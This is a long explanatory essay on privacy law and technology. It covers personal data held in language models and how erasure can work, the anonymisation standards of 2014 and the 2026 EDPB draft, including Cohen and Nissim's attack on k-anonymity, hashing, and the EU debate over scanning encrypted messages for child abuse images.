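In late November 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the chatbot stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who ChatGPT had falsely said had gone to prison for bribery, and Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake.

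The model had evidently begun to write the names before other software stopped it, so the block was in the system around the model. It affected everyone who shared a blocked name, and a name filter cannot catch a description of the same person, such as "the mayor who reported the bribery". The CNIL advises developers to prefer general rules against producing personal data over simple blacklists. That would avoid some of these problems, but software would then have to recognise personal data in any form. In *Answering the BfDI's questions on personal data in LLMs*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines doubts that this is possible, pointing out that a telephone number may belong to a public office or a private person, and that a description of someone may come from a short story or a harassment campaign.

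In April 2024 noyb, Max Schrems's privacy organisation, complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure, reportedly Schrems. OpenAI had replied that it could block answers about the complainant but could not correct only the date. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had accused of murdering two of his children. The invented story contained correct details, including his home town and the number of his children. By then OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to web search and the chatbot no longer repeated the accusation, but noyb objected that the false information might remain in the model.

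That objection shows how poorly the database comparison fits such cases. Presumably no training document accused the man of murder, and the model composed the story from patterns in other texts. If so, there was no false record to erase, and even full retraining without any page about him might not prevent a similar story. Suppression is the more direct remedy here, but Pesch notes that no method reliably detects such inventions.

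European authorities had already begun to examine ChatGPT's errors. Italy temporarily banned the chatbot in 2023, other countries opened investigations, and the EDPB set up a task force to coordinate them, according to CPO Magazine's *EDPB Report on ChatGPT*. In its May 2024 report, the task force welcomed OpenAI's efforts to warn users that answers may be wrong but found them "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

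The task force also noted that OpenAI steers people towards erasure when it cannot correct their data for technical reasons, according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. Deleting a fact from the model's weights is no easier than correcting it, despite what this practice implies, because a developer cannot find the fact in either case. "Erasure" can mean little more here than blocking certain answers and leaving the data out of later training.

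### What Germany's consultation found

In July 2025 Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI, asked companies and researchers how they deal with personal data in language models. The federal commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, wanted to avoid "unrealistic and unclear regulations" (BfDI, 2025). The authority asked seven specific questions and one open one, and evaluated 30 responses. Trade associations supplied 36 per cent of them, companies 17 per cent, researchers 13 per cent, law firms and public bodies 10 per cent each, and civil society groups and private individuals 7 per cent each. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) presented the results for the authority.

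| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Can a language model be anonymous? | Depends on the case: two thirds. Always: one sixth. Never: one sixth. |
| How high is the risk that someone extracts personal data? | Real or high: 37%. Low: 27%. Reduced by safeguards: 16%. Varies: 11%. No personal data extracted: 9%. |
| How can developers honour requests for access, correction or erasure? | At system level: 76%. Impossible to tell whether the person is affected: 16%. Machine unlearning is applicable: 4%. The law should change: 4%. |

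The percentages in the last row fit 25 answers but not 30, so the 4 per cent for unlearning probably represents one respondent. The 76 per cent for system-level measures is also ambiguous, because Bortnikov and Gosten include both output filters and further training that teaches a model to withhold personal data. Such training changes the weights, and many researchers would call it unlearning. The result therefore shows broad support for suppression, whether by filters or by training. Some respondents said these measures treat the symptoms but are the only practical option at present.

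Businesses and their associations supplied more than half of the responses, and they save a great deal of money if filters are enough. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry's association, argues that people should exercise their rights over the training data and the output but not inside the model. It says that only full retraining could delete something from a model and that this would be unreasonable, but it also says that removal from a trained model is technically impossible. These claims are different, because if retraining would work, deletion is possible but expensive, and the dispute is about who should pay for it. Pesch likewise calls removal laborious but not generally impossible, contrary to what providers claim. Pesch accepts, however, that the risk to other people's data may make a filter an adequate remedy in some cases.

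The digital policy association D64 is harsher about filters. Its *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) compares them to a leaky fence around contaminated data and argues that the GDPR guarantees unlearning as well. But D64 concedes that full compliance will probably remain technically unachievable, and it proposes filters and training that suppresses information in the output. Its practical demands are therefore closer to the industry's than its tone suggests.

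### Destroying the whole model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has avoided the problem of selective deletion by ordering companies to destroy whole models. In a case settled in 2021, the FTC alleged that Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition and kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photographs and the models it had developed with users' pictures.

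In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million to settle a case about an app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent. It also had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete the images from its face recognition system, and any models built from them, after the system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

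A company can carry out an order like this without finding a person's data in the weights. It deletes the files and their backups, and an auditor can check its storage. The remedy also discourages violations, because a company cannot keep the product it built with unlawfully obtained data. The companies in these cases were using models for their own products, but deleting a general-purpose language model would disrupt many customers who had done nothing wrong. Bogen and colleagues consider it an extreme reading of the GDPR to require erasing a whole model at one person's request. An order would also achieve little once a developer had published the weights, because other people would keep their copies.

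### Is infeasibility an excuse?

The EDPB's task force said in its 2024 report that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance" with the GDPR. It based this on the duty to build data protection into a product from the start. On this view, a company that chooses a technology from which it cannot delete data is responsible for that choice. The position is a legal choice and contains no technical misconception, because the task force did not claim that selective deletion works. However, it gives developers no guidance on how to handle a deletion request, and if an authority applied it strictly, their only safe course might be to stop offering the model.

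The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* is more flexible. It calls for realistic and proportionate solutions and allows cost and complexity to count against a request. It says developers should tell people whether they are answering a request about the training data or about the model. Where retraining would be disproportionate, developers should use robust filters or similar measures. The guidance describes the technology accurately, but the word "disproportionate" gives developers considerable discretion, and they have an interest in finding retraining too expensive.

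Desfontaines argues for remedies that are imperfect but real. In his view, language models trained on the web contain personal data and regulators should treat them like any other database, yet he does not demand that developers cut one person out of the weights. When someone asks for erasure, the developer should:

- search the training data for the person's name and tell them where it appears, so that they can try to have the original pages removed;
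- filter the person's data out of future training runs, even if the pages are still online;
- keep the person out of the results when the chatbot searches for information to use in an answer, as search engines already do after a removal request;
- train the model to respond as if the person had never appeared in its training data.

All of these steps can be done with existing techniques. Desfontaines calls searching a huge dataset for a name "a solved problem". The last step is the weakest, because such training may only hide information, which further training or rounding the model's weights can bring back. The first two steps still help because they deal with documents, which can be located. Desfontaines would offer erasure instead of correction, because letting people edit what a chatbot says about them would invite abuse, and a correction might be lost the next time web pages are collected.

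These remedies depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Desfontaines acknowledges that personal data memorised in published weights is permanently public. D64 warns that later erasure requests become practically impossible to fulfil, so developers who publish weights would have to protect people before release.

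## When is data anonymous?

Developers can try to protect people by anonymising data before they release a model or a dataset. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which is information that does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. A hospital that anonymises its patient records can publish them, sell them or keep them forever, and patients cannot demand their erasure. If patients can still be identified, the records remain personal data, and the hospital may have been breaking the law since it published them.

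Deleting names is not enough to make data anonymous, as several cases in the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014) show. In 2006 AOL published twenty million search terms from more than 650,000 users. It had replaced each user's ID with a number, but people still identified some users from their searches. Netflix removed customers' identities from over 100 million film ratings and altered the ratings slightly. Researchers then found that eight ratings, with dates accurate to within two weeks, were enough to pick out 99 per cent of the records.

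### The 2014 opinion

The Working Party was the EDPB's predecessor, and its opinion was the main European guidance on anonymisation for twelve years. It names three risks that an effective method must prevent:

- *Singling out* means isolating the records that identify one person in a dataset.
- *Linkability* means that someone can connect two records about the same person or group, in one database or in two.
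- *Inference* means deducing one fact about a person, with significant probability, from other facts in the data.

The Working Party then judges the common techniques against these risks. One of them is k-anonymity, in which the publisher makes identifying details vaguer until at least k records share each combination of them. A full date of birth becomes a year, for example, and a postcode loses its last digits. One of the Working Party's own examples is a table of five men whose postcodes all begin with 750, as Parisian ones do. The men fall into two groups:

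| Group | Number of records | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Men born in 1957 | 3 | One heart attack, two cases of high cholesterol |
| Men born in 1964 | 2 | Two heart attacks |

Here k is 2, because the smaller group has two men. The Working Party uses the table to show a weakness of the method. Anyone who knows that a man born in 1964 is in the table learns that he had a heart attack, even without knowing which record is his. A refinement called l-diversity requires several different diagnoses in each group, which makes such conclusions less certain.

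Differential privacy instead limits how much any one person's data can change the output of a computation. Suppose a hospital wants to publish the number of its patients with diabetes, which is 41 with Mia Müller's record and 40 without it. The hospital adds a random number to the count, so it might publish 39 or 43, and each figure is almost as likely without her record as with it. Formally, if two datasets differ in one record, the probability of any result from one is at most e^ε times its probability from the other, where the publisher chooses ε. (A common variant also allows a tiny extra probability, δ.) With ε at 0.1, no figure is more than about 10.5 per cent more likely with Mia's record than without it. A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accurate figures.

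The Working Party summarises its findings in a table that answers, for each technique, whether each risk remains. These are its answers for five of the techniques:

| Remaining risk | Names replaced with codes | Noise added to records | k-anonymity | l-diversity | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Yes | Yes | No | No | May not |
| Linkability | Yes | May not | Yes | Yes | May not |
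| Inference | Yes | May not | Yes | May not | May not |

"May not" presumably means the risk may be absent. A company worried mainly about singling out would therefore choose k-anonymity, which is rated "No", over differential privacy.

The Working Party qualifies the table by saying that no technique meets all three criteria with certainty and that each dataset needs its own assessment. Its doubts about differential privacy are also reasonable up to a point, since a publisher might add too little noise or answer so many queries that the noise averages out. But these are mistakes in using the method, and the Working Party gives k-anonymity an unqualified "No" despite listing similar mistakes for it, such as overlooking an identifying detail.

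### What it means to single someone out

Cohen and Nissim (2020), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, tested that "No" mathematically. They chose singling out because it is the only means of identification that the GDPR names. In their analysis, a predicate is a description that is either true or false of each person, such as "born on 15 March" or "a vegan who speaks Dutch". A predicate isolates someone if it is true of exactly one person in the original dataset. The attacker sees only what the publisher releases and tries to write such a predicate.

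No method of anonymisation can make isolation nearly impossible, because an attacker can isolate someone more than a third of the time even if the publisher releases nothing. For example, an attacker who has seen none of a dataset of 365 people chosen at random could guess the predicate "born on 15 March". The guess succeeds if exactly one person in the data has that birthday. The chance that one particular person has it and the other 364 do not is 1/365 × (364/365)³⁶⁴. Any of the 365 people could be that person, so the attacker's chance of success is 365 times as high, or about 37 per cent. The same holds for datasets of other sizes if the predicate fits about one person in n, where n is the number of people in the data.

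To show that the release leaked something, an attack has to do better than such blind guessing, but 37 per cent is the wrong baseline for most predicates. Suppose an attacker studies a release about 365 people and writes "born on 15 March, vegan, speaks Dutch and is a concert pianist", and that predicates as narrow as this isolate someone 10 per cent of the time. A blind guess this narrow would almost never succeed, because hardly anyone fits the description, so 10 per cent is strong evidence of a leak. Judged against 37 per cent, the attack would look harmless, as would a method that published somebody's complete record one time in five.

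Cohen and Nissim therefore let the baseline depend on how specific the predicate is. If a predicate is true of a share w of the population, a blind guess isolates someone with probability

n × w × (1 − w)ⁿ⁻¹

Without seeing a method's output, an attacker who picks a predicate true of one person in a million has about a 0.04 per cent chance of isolating someone in a dataset of 365 people. A method is secure under this definition if seeing its output does not noticeably raise an attacker's chance of isolating someone with a very specific predicate.

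### How a k-anonymous table helps an attacker

k-anonymity fails this test because the table itself supplies the specific predicate. A publisher who wants a useful table keeps as much detail in each group as k allows, so each group comes with a description that fits its k members and few other people.

One of Cohen and Nissim's examples uses records made of random yes-or-no values. For a concrete version, suppose an institute asks 10,000 people 1,000 yes-or-no questions and also records their dates of birth. Assume each answer is as likely to be yes as no and independent of the others. The institute puts people into groups of five, deletes the dates of birth, and hides every answer on which the five members of a group differ. The table is now k-anonymous with k = 5, because every row is identical to at least four others.

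All five people in a group give the same answer to one question in sixteen on average, so about 62 answers per group stay visible. The chance that a random outsider gave the same 62 answers is 1 in 2⁶², or about 1 in 4.6 billion billion. The visible answers therefore describe the group's five members and almost certainly nobody else on Earth.

The attacker still has to narrow five people down to one. They can try to do this by adding an arbitrary condition that about a fifth of people meet, such as "born on one of the first six days of a month". The attacker does not know the five birthdays, but the chance that exactly one of the five meets the condition is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. The combined predicate therefore isolates someone about 41 per cent of the time, while blind guessing with such a predicate would practically never work.

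A larger k has little effect on whether the last step succeeds. If the attacker uses a condition that one person in k meets, the chance that exactly one member of the group meets it is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent, when k = 10, and it falls towards 37 per cent as k grows. A larger k can still stop the attack by making the groups' descriptions vague. Ten random people would agree on only about two of the 1,000 answers, and a quarter of the population would match those two. But the institute would then have published almost nothing. A real institute would try to keep more of the data by grouping people with similar answers, which would make the descriptions specific again.

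Cohen and Nissim found the same failure in l-diversity and in t-closeness, a stricter variant that the Working Party also credits with preventing singling out.

Differential privacy passes this test. If Mia Müller's record is not in the data, a predicate that the attacker derives from the output can be true of her only by chance, with probability w. Including her record multiplies this probability by at most e^ε. The same is true of each of the n people, so the chance that the predicate isolates anyone is at most n × e^ε × w. For 365 people, a one-in-a-million predicate and ε = 1, that is about 0.1 per cent. However, the guarantee weakens if the publisher chooses a larger ε, which means less noise, so the Working Party was right to warn about adding too little. At ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000 and the upper limit exceeds 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing.

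### How far the refutation reaches

Cohen and Nissim assume that the people in the dataset are a random sample, each drawn independently. Their attacker may know how common every characteristic is in the population and has unlimited computing power, but knows nothing else about the people in the data. Real datasets often break the first assumption, for instance by including whole families, and real attackers often have other databases. These simplifications do not weaken the case against k-anonymity, because a method that is supposed to anonymise any data against any attacker must at least work on a random sample against an attacker who knows so little.

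A method that prevents singling out in a random sample may fail on less tidy data, which limits the favorable result for differential privacy. Cohen and Nissim also do not consider their test sufficient for privacy. One exact count, such as the number of diabetic patients, passes it, but a modest collection of exact counts can let an attacker isolate somebody almost every time. With differential privacy, the combined risk stays within a known limit because the ε values of separate releases add up.

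The attack also requires groups with very specific descriptions. It would not work on the Working Party's small table, because many men born in 1964 live in Paris and some of them have had heart attacks. Even when the attack works, the attacker does not learn the isolated person's name or whether the attack succeeded. Cohen and Nissim regard isolation as a possible step towards greater harm, such as linking the person's record to another database.

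The Working Party's "No" is best classed as a claim overtaken by later evidence, since the attack appeared six years afterwards, but it was also firmer than anything the Working Party had shown in 2014. One could defend it by reading "singling out" more narrowly, as picking out one row of the published table. The "No" would then be true, but only because k-anonymity by definition makes the rows look alike. Cohen and Nissim reply that the Working Party gave no mathematical analysis for its assessments, and that defining privacy as whatever some technique provides has failed before, when laws treated removing names as sufficient. Their reply is convincing because readers of the table wanted to know whether k-anonymity protects people.

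In a separate, practical criticism, El Emam and Álvarez (2015), in *A critical appraisal of the Article 29 Working Party Opinion 05/2014*, credit the Working Party with clarifying some topics but not others, and ask whether organisations can carry out its recommendations and whether these match specialists' best practice. Their questions were justified because the Working Party wrote that an effective solution stops everyone from inferring "any information" from a dataset, which would make the dataset useless. It also held that individual records remain personal data for every recipient as long as the original holder keeps the raw data. On that view, a hospital that needs its files to treat patients could never give researchers anonymous individual records.

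### The 2026 draft

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted as a draft in July 2026, update the 2014 opinion and drop both of these positions. Under the draft, the same data can be personal for a hospital and anonymous for an independent institute that receives it, if the institute has no realistic way to identify the patients. This follows a 2025 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice. As with AI models, the risk of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero. Identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently.

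The EDPB replaces the three risks with three criteria. If data meets all of them, its holder can safely treat it as anonymous.

*No Record Isolation* requires that no combination of details in the data is unique to one person. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the example of a staff dataset that has no names but still fails this test, because only one person in it is a part-time director in the legal department within a certain salary band.

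*No Linkage* requires that nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) reports the example of a board game shop that strips the names from its sales records. The records fail this test if someone can match them to a public website where customers list the games they own.

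*No Inference* requires that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about a person from the data. Suppose a company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and an internal report gives the total pay of the five on one team as €480,000. Anyone who sees both figures knows that the sixth earns €70,000. By contrast, a bank may learn from old loan records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and apply this to a new customer. Its conclusion about that customer comes from a general pattern and does not make the old records personal data about them.

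Data that fails a criterion needs further analysis, but it may still be anonymous. PPC Land describes another of the EDPB's examples, a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. The survey fails No Record Isolation because almost every set of answers is unique, but the data can still be anonymous if nothing ties the answers to a particular person.

The EDPB would ideally distinguish a general pattern from a leak by tracing how someone reached the conclusion. Where that is impossible, it suggests producing the anonymised data twice, once from the full dataset and once without the person's records. The conclusion about John Smith depends on his data if it follows only from the version that includes him, but not if it follows equally well from both.

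The EDPB's comparison closely resembles differential privacy, which also compares outputs with and without one person's data. But differential privacy sets a numerical limit on the difference for every person and every possible output, while the EDPB's comparison sets no such limit and checks only one conclusion about one person. Someone has to think of that conclusion first, so the comparison offers no protection against an attack that nobody has tried.

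### Would the new criteria catch the attack?

The draft has no equivalent of the 2014 table of techniques, so k-anonymity no longer has an official "No" against singling out. Whether a k-anonymous table now passes No Record Isolation depends on which columns the publisher made vaguer. The Working Party's table of five men would fail, because only one record combines 1957 with a heart attack, and the EDPB counts the diagnosis as part of the combination in a similar example. The institute's survey passes because every row is identical to at least four others. The EDPB says No Record Isolation can generally be tested on the published data alone, whereas Cohen and Nissim's attack isolates a person in the original data.

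The survey would probably also pass No Linkage. The EDPB expects opinion surveys without demographic details to meet that criterion, and any match would lead to five identical rows anyway.

No Inference could reveal a different problem with the survey. Suppose a market research firm already holds Mia Müller's answers to 40 of the 62 questions visible for her group. A chance match on 40 answers is extremely unlikely, so the firm can tell that she belongs to the group and read off her other 22 answers without knowing which of the five rows is hers. The Working Party recognised this weakness in 2014. The survey fails only if somebody is reasonably likely to have such a file.

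The result for Cohen and Nissim's attack is less clear. The EDPB's comparison would show that the attacker's predicate depends on Mia's data. If the institute left her out, someone else would take her place in the group, the new five would agree on a different set of answers, and Mia would almost certainly not match all of them. But the EDPB also requires that a technique produce results with enough confidence for someone to treat a person differently. In one of its examples, an attacker correctly infers a single employee's salary but can only guess which of the results is correct, and the EDPB does not count this as a violation. Cohen and Nissim's attacker is in much the same position, succeeding 41 per cent of the time without knowing which attempts succeeded.

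The survey could therefore meet all three criteria even though the attack works on it. The EDPB's test for singling out would then not apply, because it is part of the further analysis of data that has failed a criterion. This may be a defensible legal choice, since an attacker who has only the predicate, and no other data in which to look for the person, cannot yet treat anyone differently. But it would be a poor choice if regulators or companies took meeting the criteria to mean that nobody can isolate a person in the original data.

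### Reactions, and data already released

At an event in December 2025, some participants asked the EDPB to reconsider the singling-out criterion for online advertising, according to the EDPB (2026) report. Others insisted that online identifiers are personal data because companies use them to target individuals. McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* notes that the draft renames "No Singling Out" as "No Record Isolation". The commentary *Anonymisation After SRB* welcomes the underlying change, arguing that a unique record matters only if it lets someone distinguish a person and treat them differently.

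Early reactions from lawyers were mixed. A lawyer quoted by Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, called the draft "a structured and practical test". Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* describes continued caution towards any finding that data is anonymous, and William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* predicts organisations will still have to work out how to apply the criteria. Another commentary, *Context Is Not a Loophole*, warns that if lawful anonymisation becomes too unattractive, companies will keep using personal data. The public consultation closed on 30 October 2026.

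In a footnote to the draft, the EDPB states that an organisation that found its data anonymous under the 2014 opinion is not expected to assess it again, although it calls periodic reassessment good practice. A company that released a k-anonymous dataset in 2019, relying on the Working Party's table to conclude that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, can therefore leave it online without reassessing it. If identification has since become a significant risk, however, the data counts as personal again, and the company is accountable for any further use of it.

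## What can encryption protect, and can encrypted messages be scanned?

Encrypting or hashing data helps keep it secure but does not by itself make it anonymous, although companies sometimes claim that it does.

### Keys and lookup tables

Encryption turns readable text into ciphertext that looks random, and a secret key turns it back. A thief who copies a hospital's encrypted files cannot read them without the key. But the hospital has the key and can read every record, so the records are still personal data.

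If a hospital encrypts files before uploading them and doesn't share the key, the cloud company that stores them doesn't have the means to decrypt them. Under the EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines, the files are still personal data for that company because it handles them on the hospital's behalf. They can also be personal data for an independent recipient without the key, because the EDPB counts people as identifiable if the recipient is reasonably likely to get whoever controls the key to decrypt the data.

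Hashing uses no key. A hash function turns any input into a short string of characters, and nobody can run the calculation backwards. But the same input always gives the same hash, so anyone can test a guess by hashing it. There are only 10 billion ten-digit telephone numbers, so a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds and build a table linking each hash to its number.

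E-mail addresses are too varied to list in full, but a large company can hash the addresses of its own users and look for matches. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent Facebook hashed e-mail addresses knowing that Facebook would "undo the hashing", according to Minimize Regret's *No, Hashing Still Doesn’t Make Your Data Anonymous* (2024). Facebook allegedly learned who was seeking counselling and used this information to target advertisements.

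The FTC corrected the belief that hashing makes data anonymous in its blog post *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024). It wrote that hashes "can still be used to identify users", as quoted in DLA Piper's *FTC reiterates that hashed and pseudonymized data is still identifiable data* (2024). The agency had held this position since 2012, so companies that still advertised hashing as anonymisation in 2024 had ample warning.

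A company can stop outsiders from guessing the inputs behind its hashes by mixing a long secret value into each input before hashing it, but the company can still repeat the calculation. A hash can also identify someone even if nobody reverses it. In one of the EDPB's examples, several websites tell an advertising firm which pages each visitor viewed, and label the visitor with a code derived from their device. The firm never learns a name, but it recognises the same person on every site and chooses advertisements for them. The EDPB therefore treats the code as personal data.

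### Scanning before encryption

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. The messaging company passes on ciphertext that it cannot read, so it cannot check the messages for images of child sexual abuse. As a result, companies report less suspected abuse. In 2019 Facebook Messenger, which was not yet end-to-end encrypted by default, made more than 11 million reports of suspected abuse material to the American clearing house for such reports. WhatsApp, which belongs to the same company and was end-to-end encrypted, made about 400,000 in 2020.

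Officials have therefore asked whether companies could check messages on the user's phone, where they are readable. On-device scanning (or client-side scanning) would work roughly like this:

1. The company installs matching software on the phone, with a list of hashes of known abuse images.
2. When the user attaches a picture, the software shrinks it, turns it grey, brings out its main features and takes measurements from each part. These measurements form the picture's hash.
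3. The software compares this hash with the list.
4. If it finds no match, the app encrypts the picture and sends it. If it finds one, the app also sends the picture to a reviewer, who may report the user to the authorities.

The hash in step 2 is a perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when someone crops or resizes a picture. The ordinary hash used for an e-mail address changes completely if one letter of the address changes. *Separating fact from fiction on the technology* (Sexton, 2026) blurs this difference. Sexton, the chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes abuse images, writes that if two signatures match, "the underlying files match". That is practically always true of ordinary hashes, but perceptual hashes are designed to match files that differ, and they can occasionally match unrelated pictures.

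Sexton also writes that detection tools "do not break encryption". The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies* likewise denies any technical link between on-device scanning and encryption. They are right about the mathematics, since the ciphertext is as hard to read as before. But people use end-to-end encryption so that only the recipient sees their messages, and it can't keep a message secret from a scanner that reads it before it is encrypted. The Canadian Centre compares the scanner to a smoke alarm, but a smoke alarm alerts the people in the house, while the scanner alerts someone outside the conversation.

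Technical experts convened by the European Commission compared several designs before the Commission proposed a law. They rated ordinary end-to-end encryption "high" for privacy. None of the designs that scan on the phone or on a server scored above "medium" for privacy or security. Scanning entirely on the phone scored "low" for security, because someone could alter the software to miss abuse images, search for other content or flood the authorities with false reports. The experts still considered some designs promising, but their ratings don't support the expectation that scanning would leave the protection intact.

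Searches for other content are a particular worry because the matching software handles only numbers and cannot tell what a listed picture shows. In Child Safety in Europe's *Fact check Top 9 claims made on the Regulation to fight CSA* (2023), a coalition of child protection groups says that detecting other content would require "entirely different tools". For matching known images this is wrong, because adding the hash of a political cartoon to the list would be enough. MacRumors' *University Researchers Who Built a CSAM Scanning System Urge Apple* (2021) reports that two Princeton researchers who built a working prototype for encrypted services came to the same conclusion and warned against using it. The Canadian Centre answers that critics predicted the same abuses from scanning on companies' servers fifteen years earlier, and asks where those abuses are. That is a fair question about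 how likely misuse is, but it doesn't show that the technology would prevent misuse.

### Known images and new ones

Matching can only find images whose hashes are already in the database. At the American clearing house, two experts have to agree that an image shows child sexual abuse before its hash is added. The software then only has to recognise that image.

To find new abuse images, a company needs a classifier, a model trained on pictures labelled as abuse or harmless. The classifier scores each new picture, and the company flags those that score above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold finds more abuse but also flags more harmless pictures, such as family photographs from the beach. Tools for detecting grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes, score conversations in a similar way.

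The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2023), found that tools for detecting known material are accurate, but that those for new material and grooming are much less accurate. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* argues that the error rate for new material may not even be well defined. The argument has some merit, because a photograph may not show whether a person is seventeen or eighteen, and two experts could label it differently. But researchers can still measure how often a classifier agrees with a panel of experts, and the experts would presumably agree with each other on most pictures.

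### Ten billion messages

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose a messaging service carries 10 billion messages, of which one in a million, or 10,000, are illegal. A classifier that detects 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones will flag 9,000 illegal messages and about 10 million innocent ones. Fewer than one in a thousand flagged messages will be illegal, and checking them all at thirty seconds each would take about 83,000 hours.

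For known images, false alarms may be a negligible problem. PhotoDNA, the most widely used matching tool, has an estimated false alarm rate of at most one in 50 billion. If all 10 billion messages contained a picture, the expected number of false matches would be at most 0.2.

An infographic by the European Commission (2023) gave the public a more reassuring figure for the other tools, which detect new images and grooming, stating that accuracy "can reach 99.9%". This number comes from the impact assessment for the Commission's proposed law, and the assessment took it from Thorn, an American organisation that makes a classifier called Safer. CRIN's *Explaining the technology for detecting child sexual abuse online* points out that Thorn's figure is for precision, the share of flagged images that show abuse. Precision differs from the false alarm rate, which is the share of innocent images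 that the classifier flags.

The European Commission's *Comments of the services of the Commission*, a reply to a draft of the Parliament's study, confuses the two. It wrongly states that an accuracy of 99.9 per cent means "a 0,1% false positive rate". The next paragraph explains that the figure is a share of the messages flagged, not of all messages checked. In the example above, the first statement implies that about 10 million innocent messages would be flagged, and the second implies nine.

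Precision also depends on how common abuse images are in the material checked. Thorn's figure comes from bench tests, in which the classifier finds 80 per cent of the abuse images. Suppose such a test used a million pictures, half of them illegal. At 99.9 per cent precision, the classifier would flag 400,000 illegal pictures and about 400 of the 500,000 innocent ones, a false alarm rate of 0.08 per cent. If 10,000 of 10 billion messages were illegal, the same classifier would flag 8,000 of them and 8 million innocent ones, so its precision would fall to 0.1 per cent.

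The other figures in the impact assessment also came from the tools' developers. The PhotoDNA estimate comes from congressional testimony by Hany Farid, who helped develop the tool. Microsoft supplied the 88 per cent accuracy figure for its grooming detector, based on its own services. Developers know their tools best, but outsiders need to see how they tested them. heise online's *Chat control & Kutcher* reports that the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, criticised the Commission for withholding documents about Thorn on grounds of commercial confidentiality.

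Experience with unencrypted services suggests that the example is too pessimistic about how companies use classifiers. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, cites a later Commission report that gives error rates of 13 to 20 per cent for such tools. If these are shares of flagged messages, most flags were correct. Companies can get such results by choosing a high threshold, or by checking for new images only in accounts where they have already found known ones. Breyer also cites error rates of 50 to 75 per cent from German police and a former commissioner. Part of the difference may come from reports of material that is illegal in America but legal in Europe. Breyer says Microsoft could not calculate its error rate.

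### The European proposal

In May 2022, the Commission proposed its Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse, which critics call "Chat Control". Under the proposal, a court or independent authority could order a service, including an encrypted one, to search for known and new abuse images and for grooming if other measures had failed.

That July the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor concluded in a joint opinion that searching private messages for new images and grooming would be disproportionate, partly because of the error rates. They also warned that the law could lead to the scanning of everyone's communications. Their legal judgement rested on a sound reading of the technology.

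Scientists objected to the technical premises in a 2023 open letter. They did not expect anyone to develop a reliable scanner for users' devices within ten to twenty years, and predicted that scanning a single app would produce millions of errors a day. In the CDT's *Letter from Public Interest Technologists* (2023), another group wrote that even matching known images "carries a high risk of error". That claim is hard to reconcile with the PhotoDNA estimate, unless it refers to innocent pictures that people deliberately make to match.

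The Canadian Centre asked how the scientists had arrived at "millions" of false alarms, since they had complained that no open evaluation of the tools existed. The figure partly reflects the volume of messages. At 10 billion messages a day, a false alarm rate of only one in ten thousand would produce a million errors daily. But the scientists had to assume that rate, just as the Commission had to trust the developers.

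The Commission rejected the Parliament study's similar doubts about encrypted services. It cited a 2022 paper by two British government experts, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, as evidence that scanning could preserve privacy. The paper describes possible designs, which is some evidence of feasibility, but it is not a test of a working system on hundreds of millions of phones.

By the summer of 2025, a revised draft covered only images and web links. Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal* reports that researchers from 34 countries still opposed it. In their letter, quoted in Muffett's *it is simply not feasible to perform detection*, they call detection of known and new material at this scale infeasible "with an acceptable level of accuracy". Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025) reports that in November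 2025 the Council, which represents the national governments, dropped the explicit duty to scan.

Since then, the negotiations have mostly concerned voluntary scanning, which Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo carry out. A temporary law of July 2026 permits it until April 2028 but excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. By June, negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude such messages from the permanent law as well, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The Parliament wants searches limited to known material and to particular users, with prior approval. At least nine governments want to let companies search for new images and grooming too.

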